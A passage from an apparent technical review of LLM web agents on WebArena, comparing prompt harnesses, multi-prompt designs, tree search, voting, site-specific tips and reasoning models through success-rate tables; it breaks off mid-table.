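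Later single-prompt agents have more memory. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents tools for testing web agents, including a default agent called GenericAgent. Its prompt includes every earlier action on the task, the reasoning the model wrote before each one, and an error message if the last action failed. If the harness can't parse the model's reply, it prompts the model again, up to a total of four attempts, so a step can take more than one call.

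### The 2023 baselines

Zhou and colleagues tested three models with and without two parts of the prompt: the instruction to reason before acting and the hint that a task may be impossible. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Reasoning | Hint | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | yes | yes | 5.05 | 4.00 | 27.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | yes | 6.41 | 4.90 | 38.89 |
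| GPT-3.5 | yes | yes | 8.75 | 6.44 | 58.33 |
| GPT-4 | yes | yes | 11.70 | 8.63 | 77.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | no | 5.10 | 4.90 | 8.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | no | 6.16 | 6.06 | 8.33 |
| GPT-4 | yes | no | 14.41 | 13.02 | 44.44 |

Reasoning before acting raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 6.41% to 8.75%, or 19 more tasks. Seven of the 19 were impossible tasks, on which the agent only had to answer "N/A". On feasible tasks, the number of successes rose by nearly a third, from 38 to 50, but luck could explain much of that increase. Without the hint, reasoning raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

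GPT-4 did better without the hint because, as the previous section described, the hint made it give up on more than half of the feasible tasks. But GPT-3.5 with reasoning did worse without it, and its success rate fell from 8.75% to 6.16%. Almost all of that fall came from impossible tasks, where its successes dropped from 21 to 3, while its successes on feasible tasks hardly changed (50 and 47). A researcher who tested the hint only on GPT-3.5 would have kept it and underestimated GPT-4.

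Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on similar tasks. GPT-4 completed every version of a task for only four of the 61 templates in Zhou and colleagues' analysis of consistency, and GPT-3.5 did so for none.

These models are now very old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. But many later papers compare their agents with this prompt, so its weaknesses still affect how large their gains appear.

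### Changing the page text, the memory and the actions

Yang and colleagues built AgentOccam to test how much a single-prompt agent could improve without extra prompts, worked examples or search. They reran the WebArena baseline with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and then added five changes one at a time. Each row below includes all the changes above it. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word.

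| Version | Success rate | Steps per task | Tokens read from pages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena baseline | 16.5% | 6.2 | 2,210 |
| Fewer actions | 25.9% | 13.3 | 1,652 |
| No scrolling, whole page at once | 31.7% | 12.7 | 3,376 |
| Simpler page text | 37.1% | 12.0 | 2,891 |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 8.6 | 3,051 |
| Planning actions | 43.1% | 9.0 | 2,931 |

The model and the repaired evaluators are the same in every row.

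The largest gain, 9.4 points, came from shortening the action list. The new list left out hovering, key combinations, switching tabs and going directly to an address. The baseline agent had gone directly to an address 511 times, often without knowing what was there. The new list also added a command for taking notes and, for tasks on several sites, one for returning to the home page. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer distractions, but the agent also took twice as many steps, so some of the gain may have come from the extra steps.

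Removing the scroll action made the prompt longer, because the agent now received the whole page. The change helped most on the forum, where success rose from 33.0% to 52.8%, and on GitLab, where it rose from 24.4% to 35.0%.

Next, Yang and colleagues shortened the page text. An accessibility tree often lists a link and its label as two elements with the same words, so AgentOccam merges them. It also turns tables into a compact text format. The success rate in the CMS, which has many tables, rose from 25.3% to 37.4%. On GitLab it fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, and they report that the agent sometimes overlooked simpler solutions there.

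The fourth change gave the agent a memory of earlier pages. With each action, the model lists the numbers of the page elements that mattered for its decision. The harness keeps only these elements and their neighbours in the page's structure. In one example, the agent searches Google for the email address of a dean at Stanford. The next prompt contains the search box and its buttons from the first page, but not the links to Gmail, advertising or privacy terms.

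This memory made the agent much more likely to finish. It issued 801 stop commands across the 812 tasks, up from 571, and took 8.6 steps per task instead of 12.0. But the success rate rose by only 1.1 points, so many of the additional attempts it finished must have had a wrong result.

The last change added the "branch" and "prune" commands for editing a plan. The harness also removes the pages of earlier sub-plans from the prompt when the agent starts a new one. The success rate rose by 4.9 percentage points, or about 40 tasks. However, the agent used "branch" only 34 times and "prune" 47 times in the whole benchmark. The commands alone would explain the gain only if about half of those uses had turned a failure into a success. More likely, some of the gain came from having the plan in the prompt, or from chance. The agent also went back to an earlier page 339 times, up from 94, which suggests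 that the new prompt changed its behaviour even when it didn't edit the plan.

Because the changes are cumulative, the table doesn't show what each would do alone. The memory might have helped more, for example, if the page text had still been long and repetitive.

The changes also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the series with it on 190 tasks, its success rate rose from 11.6% to 33.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 44.2% for GPT-4-Turbo on the same tasks. The planning commands added 7.4 points for GPT-4-Turbo but only 1.6 points, or about three tasks, for Gemini.

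None of these changes helped with tasks that involve more than one site. The baseline completed 8 of those 48 tasks (16.7%) and the final agent completed 7 (14.6%).

### The same harness with six models

AgentOccam's ablation changes the harness and keeps the model fixed. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* reports an experiment that changes only the model, in which GenericAgent ran all 812 tasks with each of six models. The agent read the accessibility tree without screenshots and could take up to 30 steps per task.

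| Model | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 1.6 |
| o1-mini | 28.6% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.0% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 1.3 |

The standard error measures how much a score might vary by chance. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The order of GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is less certain, and Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini are nearly tied. Claude averaged 6.8 steps per task, and its full run cost about $139, or 17 cents per task.

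The best model scored 18.8 points above the worst. In AgentOccam's experiment, changing the harness changed the score by 26.6 points. Both ranges depend on what the researchers chose to compare, and a weaker model or a worse prompt would widen either. Still, they show that the harness can matter as much as the choice among a given year's leading models.

AgentOccam scored 43.1% and GenericAgent scored 31.4% with GPT-4o, but the two results used different models and evaluators, so the gap doesn't show that AgentOccam is the better harness. Yang and colleagues used evaluators they had repaired, while BrowserGym's documentation describes the original style of checks, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

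Another comparison in the paper shows how hard it is to separate the model's effect from the harness's. An earlier study with a very similar agent measured 23.5% for GPT-4o, nearly eight points lower. The paper suggests that OpenAI's additional training had improved the model, or that parts of the public benchmark had entered its training data. Some of the gain may also have come from memory, because the newer agent could see all its earlier reasoning and the older one couldn't.

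The table is useful for comparing the six models in one harness. However, they all date from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so it doesn't show what a single-prompt agent could achieve today.

### Acting step by step or planning in advance

An agent that decides on one action at a time might stray from its goal. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) tested whether a complete plan would help. Their step-by-step agent is a revised version of the WebArena baseline. Their other agent makes one extra model call at the start to write a numbered plan from the task and the first page, then includes that plan in every later prompt.

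The two differ less than their labels suggest. The planning agent still reads each page and chooses one action at a time, and it is instructed to adapt if the plan doesn't fit what it sees. The experiment therefore tests the effect of putting a plan in the prompt, not the performance of an agent that carries out a fixed list of actions.

Both agents used GPT-4o mini and attempted all 812 tasks by March 2026, with a limit of 30 steps. The paper reports overall success rates of 38.41% for the agent that acts step by step and 36.29% for the one that plans in advance. These rates don't match the paper's results for each site.

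| Site | Step by step | Plan in advance | Change printed in the paper | Change calculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 7.69% | 3.85% | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| GitLab | 12.33% | 10.96% | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| Map | 10.39% | 12.99% | −2.60 | +2.60 |
| Forum | 4.00% | 8.00% | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Shop | 5.00% | 2.51% | +4.00 | −2.49 |
| All | 38.41% | 36.29% | −2.12 | −2.12 |

No site has a rate above 13%, so their average can't be higher than that. Weighted by the usual number of tasks per site, the rates average about 8% for the step-by-step agent and 7% for the planning agent. The 48 tasks that span several sites can't explain the discrepancy, because even if the step-by-step agent had completed all of them, its total would be only about 13%.

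The site rates add up to 39.41 and 38.31, close to the reported totals. Somebody may have added the percentages instead of averaging them, though the sums don't match exactly. Other results for GPT-4o mini also make 38.41% hard to believe. It scored 17.4% in GenericAgent, which has a better memory than the WebArena baseline.

Two of the printed changes have the wrong sign, and this affects the paper's argument. Shahnovsky and Dror conclude that planning helps in the shop and on the forum because pages there have a predictable layout. But in their own results, planning roughly halved the success rate in the shop and raised it on the map.

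Whichever totals are right, the experiment doesn't show that one approach is better. With one attempt per task, chance could explain a gap of 2.12 points at a success rate near 38%, or a gap of one point near 8%.

#### What the agents did at each step

The step-level results don't depend on the disputed totals, except where they cover only successful tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded their actions. A language model then judged which of the agents' actions had the same meaning as the human ones.

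| Measure | Step by step | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| The same, in successful tasks only | 89% | 63% |
| Steps where the action taken matched the one announced | 82% | 89% |
| Actions that didn't repeat the one before | 79% | 81% |
| Departures from the human route followed by a return | 36% | 31% |
| Required parts present in the answer, for tasks with several | 22% | 12% |
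| Steps per task (humans: 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

The planning agent followed the human route less closely and took about five more steps per task, partly because it had to write its plan before it had seen most of the pages. For the task about walking from MIT to Harvard and then driving to the airport, its plan filled in the two places and clicked "Go" but didn't select walking directions. A person who opens the form can see that walking isn't the default and selects it.

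An agent that departs from the human route isn't necessarily making a mistake, since most WebArena tasks have several valid solutions. The 82% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because an agent that takes twice as many steps as a person has more chances to match each human step. An agent can match most of the human steps and still fail the task because it misses one crucial setting or value.

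The gap between announced and executed actions comes partly from the harness. In one run, the model wrote `scroll [direction=down]`, which the harness rejected because the valid form was `scroll [down]`. The prompt's list of actions shows the word "direction" inside the brackets for scrolling, so the model had followed the instructions too literally. A clearer line in the prompt would probably prevent this error.

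### Which single-prompt agent should others have to beat?

Papers on new web agents often report a gain over a single-prompt baseline, but the size of that gain depends on which baseline they chose. SteP, for example, is an agent with 14 strategies that people wrote for WebArena's tasks. When Yang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4-Turbo, on the same sites and with the same repaired evaluators as their own agents, it scored 33.3%. That is twice the WebArena baseline's 16.5% but almost ten points below AgentOccam's 43.1%. Someone who saw only the first comparison could conclude that a web agent needs hand-written strategies.

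Even agents with the same name can have different prompts. Shahnovsky and Dror call their step-by-step agent the WebArena agent, but they moved the task to the top of the prompt, corrected a contradictory formatting instruction, and replaced a worked example with one about the map's directions form. Any of these changes could affect the score, as the sentence about impossible tasks did in 2023.

No single prompt is best for every model, either. *WorkArena* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of office tasks, reports a random search over prompt settings for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Only Llama 3 did best with its earlier reasoning included in the prompt, and only GPT-4o did best with long descriptions of the actions. The search didn't use WebArena tasks, and a random search can miss good combinations, but the results suggest that a prompt tuned for one model may put another at a disadvantage.

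Beating AgentOccam or the BrowserGym agent with the same model, evaluators and step budget is a much harder test for a new agent than beating the original 2023 prompt. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious tasks on the WebArena sites, adopted both as baselines because researchers use them widely and because they were among the strongest open-source agents. Both agents were designed around 2024 models, so a fair test with a current model would also include some tuning of the baseline's prompt and action list for that model.

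## What do additional prompts add?

In tests that keep the model fixed, adding a prompt to a web agent, such as one that checks a proposed action, usually raises the success rate by about three to six percentage points. That gain is often too few tasks to rule out luck. Page summaries gave a small model a much larger gain. The highest-scoring agents also have human-written instructions about WebArena's sites, so part of their lead may come from those instructions rather than from additional prompts.

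### A planner and an executor

The simplest multi-prompt design is Plan-and-Act's planner and executor. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) divides the work among four prompts. The planner proposes several versions of only the next sub-plan, and the operator turns a sub-plan into browser actions. The evaluator then checks whether the agent performed the actions described, and the fourth prompt is for reflection.

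Planning only the next part of the task avoids a weakness of the agent that Shahnovsky and Dror tested, which planned the whole task from the first page, including the type of action for each step. Planning did not clearly improve that agent's results, but it had no separate executor, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that plan one part at a time and have one.

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested agents in the style of Plan-and-Act and varied how many plans and actions the model proposed. More proposals didn't steadily raise the success rate. Neither experiment compares the same agent with and without its planner, so neither shows what the planner adds.

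### A library of prompts for sub-tasks

In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 prompts for common kinds of work on the WebArena sites, such as searching through orders. They call each prompt a policy. A policy can act on the page, start another policy, or finish and return a result. The harness keeps the active policies in a stack, and the newest one is in control.

One task is to find all commits (saved code changes) that a user made across all repositories. A list-searching policy goes through the repositories and starts a new copy of itself for each one, which goes through the commits and returns what it finds. Each copy has its own short history, so its prompt doesn't fill up with pages from other repositories.

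To test whether the division matters, Sodhi and colleagues also put the library's instructions and examples into a single prompt, limited to either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. All three versions used GPT-4 Turbo. The success rates are averages over task templates.

| Site | One prompt, 4,000 tokens | One prompt, 8,000 tokens | SteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 28% | 20% | 37% |
| CMS | 17% | 18% | 24% |
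| Forum | 17% | 30% | 59% |
| GitLab | 20% | 23% | 32% |
| Map | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 20% | 23% | 33% |

Doubling the length of the single prompt improved performance little overall and worsened it on the shopping site. Sodhi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of attending to the relevant part of a long prompt. But SteP's 14 prompts can each have up to 4,000 tokens, so the 8,000-token single prompt probably didn't contain all of their guidance. SteP may have done better partly because it had more guidance available. Current models can read much longer prompts, so a rerun with all 14 prompts combined into one would be a fairer test.

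SteP makes more calls than the single-prompt version, but they are shorter. Its successful attempts used 22,700 input tokens on average, compared with 52,000 for the 8,000-token prompt. Dividing the work among policies also causes a new kind of failure, in which a policy that receives too little information can't report what is missing to the policy that started it. The agent may then loop endlessly.

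### A critic that chooses among proposed actions

Yang and colleagues noticed that AgentOccam often had some chance of producing the right action at an important step but produced a different one. So they made a version that lists all suitable actions at each step and uses a second GPT-4 Turbo prompt, the judge, to pick one. This takes two calls per step.

The judge raised the success rate from 43.1% to 45.7%, or about 21 more of the 812 tasks. A gain of that size could be due to chance. The largest improvements were on the forum (from 61.3% to 67.0%) and the map (from 46.8% to 52.3%). When a task required choosing a forum for a post, the original agent tended to pick one from the first list it saw. With the judge, it searched for keywords from the post or looked through the whole list before choosing.

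The experiment adds a judge, but it also changes the first prompt so that the model lists several actions. Writing out the alternatives might improve the model's choice even without the judge.

### Tree search with backtracking

A judge can only choose among actions on the current page. WebOperator, the tree-search agent by Dihan and colleagues, can also return to an earlier page and try an action it had passed over. One cycle works as follows:

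1. The model proposes three actions. The harness varies the prompt for each proposal, for example by including more or less of the history.
2. The harness rejects impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, and asks for replacements.
3. Another prompt scores the actions.
4. The harness merges duplicates and adds the rest to a list of at most four untried actions.
5. It picks an action from the list, based on the score, the risk and the progress so far. If the action belongs to an earlier page, the harness goes back there first.

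Returning to an earlier page is difficult because the page may have changed. WebOperator reopens the nearest page that it can restore from its address, then repeats the later clicks in a second browser tab. At each click it compares the page with a saved copy, and it gives up if they differ. Some actions, such as submitting an order, change the site permanently. If the network traffic shows such a change, WebOperator discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.

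With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks. Dihan and colleagues added its parts one at a time on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Success rate | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Only currently possible types of action | 49.0% | 9.2 |
| Invalid actions rejected before execution | 53.6% | 8.7 |
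| Several proposals per step, varied and merged | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Handling of permanent changes, restorable pages | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Better rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Backtracking in a second tab | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Almost half of the total gain came from changes made before the agent proposed more than one action per step. These changes are mostly fixed rules that stop the agent from wasting steps, and a single-prompt agent could use them too. The remaining changes added 6.4 points, or ten tasks, and required 3.6 times as many proposed actions.

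With plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer of the 155 tasks. The search helped only after Dihan and colleagues improved how the agent chose its next action. With so few tasks, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

WebOperator returned to an earlier page at least once in about 40% of its successes on the full benchmark. Some of these successes may not have needed tree search, since an ordinary agent can also press the back button or find another route.

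### Page summaries and written memory

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) uses additional prompts mainly to read web pages. Its harness divides each page into sections, such as a menu, a table or a form, and a model writes a one-sentence summary of each. At every step, the agent uses one prompt to select the relevant sections from their summaries, further prompts to extract details from those sections, and a last prompt to combine the details into a paragraph. The agent uses this paragraph to choose its action and keeps it as its memory of the page.

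WebChallenger has two other main parts. Before the first task, a program explores each site by clicking its links and menus, then saves a map of what it finds. The agent can also perform some longer operations, such as filling in and submitting a form, as a single action with its own series of prompts.

The agent completed 56.3% of WebArena's tasks using GLM-4-32B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, and an even smaller model that describes images. The matched tests used the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

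| Version with GLM-4-32B | Success rate | Steps per task | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.8% | 7.2 | 1,850 |
| Without the saved site map | 51.2% | 7.3 | 1,781 |
| Without longer operations | 49.1% | 9.9 | 2,109 |
| Without page summaries | 41.2% | 11.3 | 8,793 |
| GenericAgent, a single-prompt agent | 19.4% | not reported | not reported |

The page summaries made the largest difference, adding 17.6 points. Without them, the model had to read the whole accessibility tree and choose an action in one prompt almost five times as long. The agent also lost its written memory of earlier pages, since its history then contained only past actions, so the test measures the combined value of summaries and memory. Success on CMS tasks fell from 60.0% to 27.3%, which fits AgentOccam's earlier finding that long CMS pages are hard for a model to read.

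A stronger model may need less help with reading. Hwang and colleagues reached 68.7% with GPT-5 in the full system but report component tests only for GLM-4-32B.

The WebArena-Lite audit by Gan and colleagues includes a simpler test of written memory. Their agent used the small model Qwen3.5 9B, without any training on web tasks, and had 25 steps per task. The version that only chose actions completed 23 of 165 tasks (13.9%), while the version that also had the audit's action-checking and memory prompts completed 31 (18.8%).

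The result is in the same direction as WebChallenger's, but eight tasks are weak evidence. Gan and colleagues ran each version once and scored it only with the original evaluator, which in their GPT-5.5 runs missed 9 to 14 completed tasks per setting. They didn't run GPT-5.5 without the memory, so the audit doesn't show whether a strong model benefits from it.

### A team of specialised prompts

OpAgent, which scored 71.6%, combines several of these ideas. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, describe four modules:

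- The planner looks at a screenshot, a to-do list and feedback on the last step, and writes the next instruction in words.
- The grounder finds the right place on the screenshot and turns the instruction into a click, text entry or scroll.
- The reflector compares the page with the intended result, records useful information and reports obstacles such as a login page.
- The summariser reads the notes and screenshots at the end and writes the answer.

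The grounder is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B that Guo and colleagues trained to locate page elements. The other modules use Gemini 3 Pro.

Guo and colleagues report no test that removes one of the four modules. They argue that a single model isn't enough for complex web tasks, since their best one completed only 38.1% of WebArena even with five attempts at each task. But that model was a version of Qwen3-VL-32B, which is far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and its prompts lacked the site-specific advice that OpAgent's had. OpAgent's lead of more than 33 points therefore combines the effects of the model, the advice and the division of work.

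The evidence is better for ColorBrowserAgent, which scored 71.2% with GPT-5. *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt to choose actions and another to summarise progress and check recent actions against human-written tips. On WebArena-Lite, the full agent scored 72.6%. Without the second prompt it scored 68.8%, or about six fewer tasks. With a strong model, then, the extra prompt seems to help a little.

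### What the extra calls cost

With both of these extra prompts, the agent in the audit's memory test makes three calls per step. If it uses all 25 steps, that is

25 × 3 = 75 calls

compared with 25 for the version that only chooses actions. Even with a budget of 15 steps, it could make 45 calls.

| Agent | Approximate number of calls |
|---|---|
| Single-prompt agent | 1 per step |
| AgentOccam with judge | 2 per step |
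| Action analysis and memory | 3 per step |
| OpAgent, if each module makes one call | 3 per step and 1 at the end |
| WebOperator | 31 proposed actions per task, plus scoring |
| WebChallenger | about 21 per step, or 150 per task |

The WebChallenger figures are estimates. Hwang and colleagues report 47.0 million tokens for the 165 tasks and an average prompt of 1,850 tokens, which implies about 25,400 calls. Without page summaries, the same calculation gives about 25 calls per task.

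WebChallenger makes six times as many calls with page summaries as without them, but it uses only 31% more tokens (about 285,000 per task instead of 218,000) because most of its prompts are short and it finishes in fewer steps. Model providers usually charge by the token, so comparing the number of calls can greatly overstate the difference in price. The number of calls matters more for speed, since many calls have to wait for the result of the previous one.

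The step budget affects the comparison too. WebOperator's success rate was 24.4% with 5 steps, 42.7% with 10, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20. It was still rising at the largest budget, so a multi-prompt agent could beat a single-prompt agent simply because it was allowed more steps.

### Would one prompt do as well with the same number of calls?

A single-prompt agent can also use extra model calls, by sending the same prompt several times at each step and taking the most common action. If this works as well as adding a critic or a planner, the special prompts aren't responsible for the gain.

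Lee and colleagues tested this on WebArena-Lite with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They compared plain voting with an arbiter, an extra prompt that selects one of the proposed actions, much like AgentOccam's judge. Before either method, a small additional prompt grouped actions that meant the same thing. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Method at each step | Success rate | Tokens per task |
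|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 |
| Vote among 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1,800,000 |
| Arbiter chooses among 5 | 42.8% | 442,000 |
| Ten arbiters vote on 5 proposals | 44.6% | 899,000 |
| Arbiter only when the proposals disagree | 47.9% | 405,000 |

At nearly the same cost, voting scored 42.4% and the arbiter 42.8%, which is no real difference. Voting's gain of 3.6 points was also similar to the 2.6 points that AgentOccam gained from its judge. This suggests that much of a critic's benefit comes from having several proposals, though the two experiments used different models and harnesses. Having several proposals doesn't always help, however. In WebOperator, generating several proposals per step instead of one, without merging or varied prompts, changed the success rate from 53.6% to 52.9%.

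The arbiter did better when Lee and colleagues used it selectively. They measured the margin between the two most popular actions:

margin = share of votes for the first − share of votes for the second

The harness follows the majority when its margin in vote share is large and calls the arbiter when the margin is small. If four of five proposals are to click "Reports" and one is to scroll, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A three-to-two split gives a margin of 0.2.

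The 47.9% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several thresholds that Lee and colleagues tried on the same tasks. The average over all thresholds was 45.6%, still higher than the scores for voting and for always using the arbiter.

They think selective use works because an arbiter sometimes overrules a correct majority. The agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs where the arbiter never overruled a clear majority, and in 35.0% of the others. Part of this difference could arise because hard tasks tend to take more steps, which gives the arbiter more chances to overrule the majority and the agent more chances to fail. The higher score with selective use is better evidence.

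A critic sometimes scores higher than voting. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, one proposal per step scored 22.6%, a vote among five scored 20.2% and the arbiter scored 27.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Whole-task retries are harder to compare fairly. Guo and colleagues' 38.1% is a "pass@5" score, which counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. The evaluator in effect picks the successful attempt, but a user with five different answers wouldn't know which to trust. A fair test would need a way to choose an attempt without the reference answer. A failed attempt may also change the site, for example by placing the wrong order, and the agent couldn't reset a real site.

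Lee and colleagues' experiment is about choosing actions, so it doesn't show whether repeated calls could replace page summaries or a written memory. Voting seems less likely to help with those tasks, because five calls with the same prompt may all miss an important table in a very long page.

### Knowledge of the sites

Additional prompts often come with additional information. SteP's policies contain instructions about particular WebArena sites, and OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent have site-specific tips. An agent could receive the same information in a single prompt, so the effect of the information needs to be tested separately from the effect of using more prompts.

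In the tests below, researchers added site knowledge to an agent while keeping the model the same. The Guide Text results include the corrections from human review.

| Knowledge added | Agent | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteP's strategies | AgentOccam, GPT-4 Turbo | WebArena | 43.1% | 41.1% |
| Guide Text, 15 steps | GPT-5.5 with memory | WebArena-Lite | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| Guide Text, 25 steps | GPT-5.5 with memory | WebArena-Lite | 34.6% | 38.2% |
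| 52 human-written tips | ColorBrowserAgent, GPT-5 | WebArena-Lite | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| The same 52 tips | ColorBrowserAgent, GPT-5 | WebChoreArena | 34.4% | 47.4% |

The effect varies because advice can be wrong for a particular task. Adding SteP's strategies to AgentOccam raised its success rate in the shop from 40.6% to 46.5% but lowered it in the CMS from 45.6% to 36.3%. The strategies helped when the task was to draft a message to the shop owner, because they included an instruction not to press the submit button. For the forum site, they included an instruction to open the alphabetical list of all forums. In one task, the agent was already in a suitable forum but kept leaving it to look at the list.

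ColorBrowserAgent has almost the same tip about the alphabetical list, and it completed 87.4% of the forum tasks. GPT-5 may be better than GPT-4 Turbo at recognising when a tip doesn't apply. The wording could also matter, since ColorBrowserAgent's tip applies only when the agent needs to find a relevant forum.

Guide Text also had mixed effects. With 25 steps, 20 tasks changed from failure to success and 14 from success to failure. If the guides had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. The guides seemed most useful in the CMS, where a report has a fixed route through the menus, but they hurt performance on the map. In one map task, an incomplete guide led the agent to the wrong café near a library.

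On the 20 tasks that the agent completed only with a guide, the guide reduced the average number of actions from 15.0 to 8.9. Gan and colleagues take this as evidence that good guidance prevents aimless exploration. It probably does, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because all 20 runs without a guide failed, and failed runs are often long.

#### The case for hand-written guidance

People who use an agent at work would normally explain their systems to it, as they would to a new employee. This needn't take long, since Wang's team wrote all 52 of their tips in less than one working day. Their instructions were to explain how a site works, not how to complete one particular task. For example, one tip explains how to add members to a GitLab project, and another how to generate a report in the CMS.

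The results on WebChoreArena, which has different tasks on the same sites, support this approach. Wang and colleagues kept the tips unchanged, and the success rate rose by 13 points, more than on WebArena-Lite. Tips that only contained solutions to individual WebArena tasks would have been of little use there.

They also used the agent in a commercial travel-planning service, where user satisfaction was 19.3% higher than with the previous system. This is weak evidence that the tips help, because the previous system used a search engine and wasn't a web agent.

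#### The objection that it fits the test

Wang and colleagues wrote the tips after studying the agent's failures on WebArena tasks, then tested the agent on WebArena. They froze the tips before the final run, but the tips already reflected what the benchmark requires, so an agent without such preparation faces a harder test.

Some of the tips also go beyond how the software works and settle what an ambiguous request means. Under one tip, an order counts as "out of delivery" if its status is "processing". Under another, the agent should commit changes to the main branch of a repository unless the task asks for a new branch. These choices help the agent agree with WebArena's annotators, but another shop or software team might choose differently. Guide Text has a similar problem, since Gan and colleagues found one guide that revealed an intermediate result and may have given away part of the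 answer.

This objection applies less to WebChallenger's saved site map, because a program makes the map without seeing any tasks and can also explore a new site. The map added 7.6 points on WebArena-Lite, about as much as ColorBrowserAgent gained from its tips, although the two agents used very different models.

ColorBrowserAgent's 71.2% with tips is a reasonable estimate of what it can do on these sites after someone has prepared it for them. For a site nobody has prepared it for, the 65.4% without tips is the better starting point. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from fitting the test by writing tips from failures on half of WebArena's 241 templates and scoring the agent on the other half. Dividing the 812 tasks at random wouldn't work as well, because tasks from one template often need the same route and could end up in both halves.

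## Do reasoning models make better web agents?

Reasoning models have often scored higher than ordinary models on WebArena, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. But in the comparisons with the largest gaps, the models also differ in age, training and possibly harness. In the most closely matched pair, the reasoning model led by 5.5 points. Changing only the prompt moved another reasoning model's score by 21 points. Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within one model give mixed results.

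### Ordinary and reasoning models on WebArena-Lite

*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap. The paper introduced WebAgent-R1, an agent trained by RL, and compared it with several models that had no training on web tasks. The table shows success rates for five of these models on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Model | Kind | Shop | CMS | GitLab | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
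| GPT-4o | ordinary | 11.1% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ordinary | 17.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 20.0% | 25.7% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 28.9% | 45.7% | 43.3% | 36.9% |
| o3 | reasoning | 33.3% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

These scores are now out of date. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports 62.3% for both GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in a coding agent with up to 50 steps per task. The older table is still useful because it compares ordinary and reasoning models, which is hard to do with today's leading models because nearly all of them reason.

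Wei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better web agents, probably because they can break a goal into parts and keep track of how the page changes. The best evidence in the table comes from two Qwen models. Alibaba built QwQ-32B from the same base model as Qwen2.5-32B, so they are the same size and share much of their training. QwQ completed 37 tasks and Qwen2.5 completed 28. Judging by the percentages, four of the nine extra tasks were on GitLab, two were in the CMS and one was in the shop, while QwQ did slightly worse on the map.

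If the two models were equally good, a gap of nine tasks or more would appear by chance about one time in five. The training that turned QwQ into a reasoning model may also have improved other abilities, such as following instructions. This comparison therefore suggests but does not establish that reasoning has a modest benefit.

#### Why GPT-4o and o3 are not a matched pair

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much larger, at 25.5 points or 42 tasks. But o3 is about a year newer, and OpenAI hasn't published the size or training data of either model. Reasoning is only one of many things that may have changed between them.

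The two scores may come from different harnesses. For each baseline, Wei and colleagues reported the higher of their own result and one from earlier literature. GPT-4o's result seems to have come from the literature, judging by the map scores. The other four models' map scores all fit a set of 26 tasks (o3's 38.5%, for example, is 10 out of 26), but GPT-4o's 20.0% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 26.

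GPT-4o's score also depends heavily on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists GPT-4o scores on the full WebArena ranging from 13.1% for the model alone to 54.6% in WebOperator. The 13.9% in the table is near the bottom of that range.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) ran both models in the same harness, and o3's lead almost disappeared. The tests used WebArena's default setup, with a step-by-step reasoning prompt, on every site except the map.

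| Site | GPT-4o | o3 | Steps per success, GPT-4o | Steps per success, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
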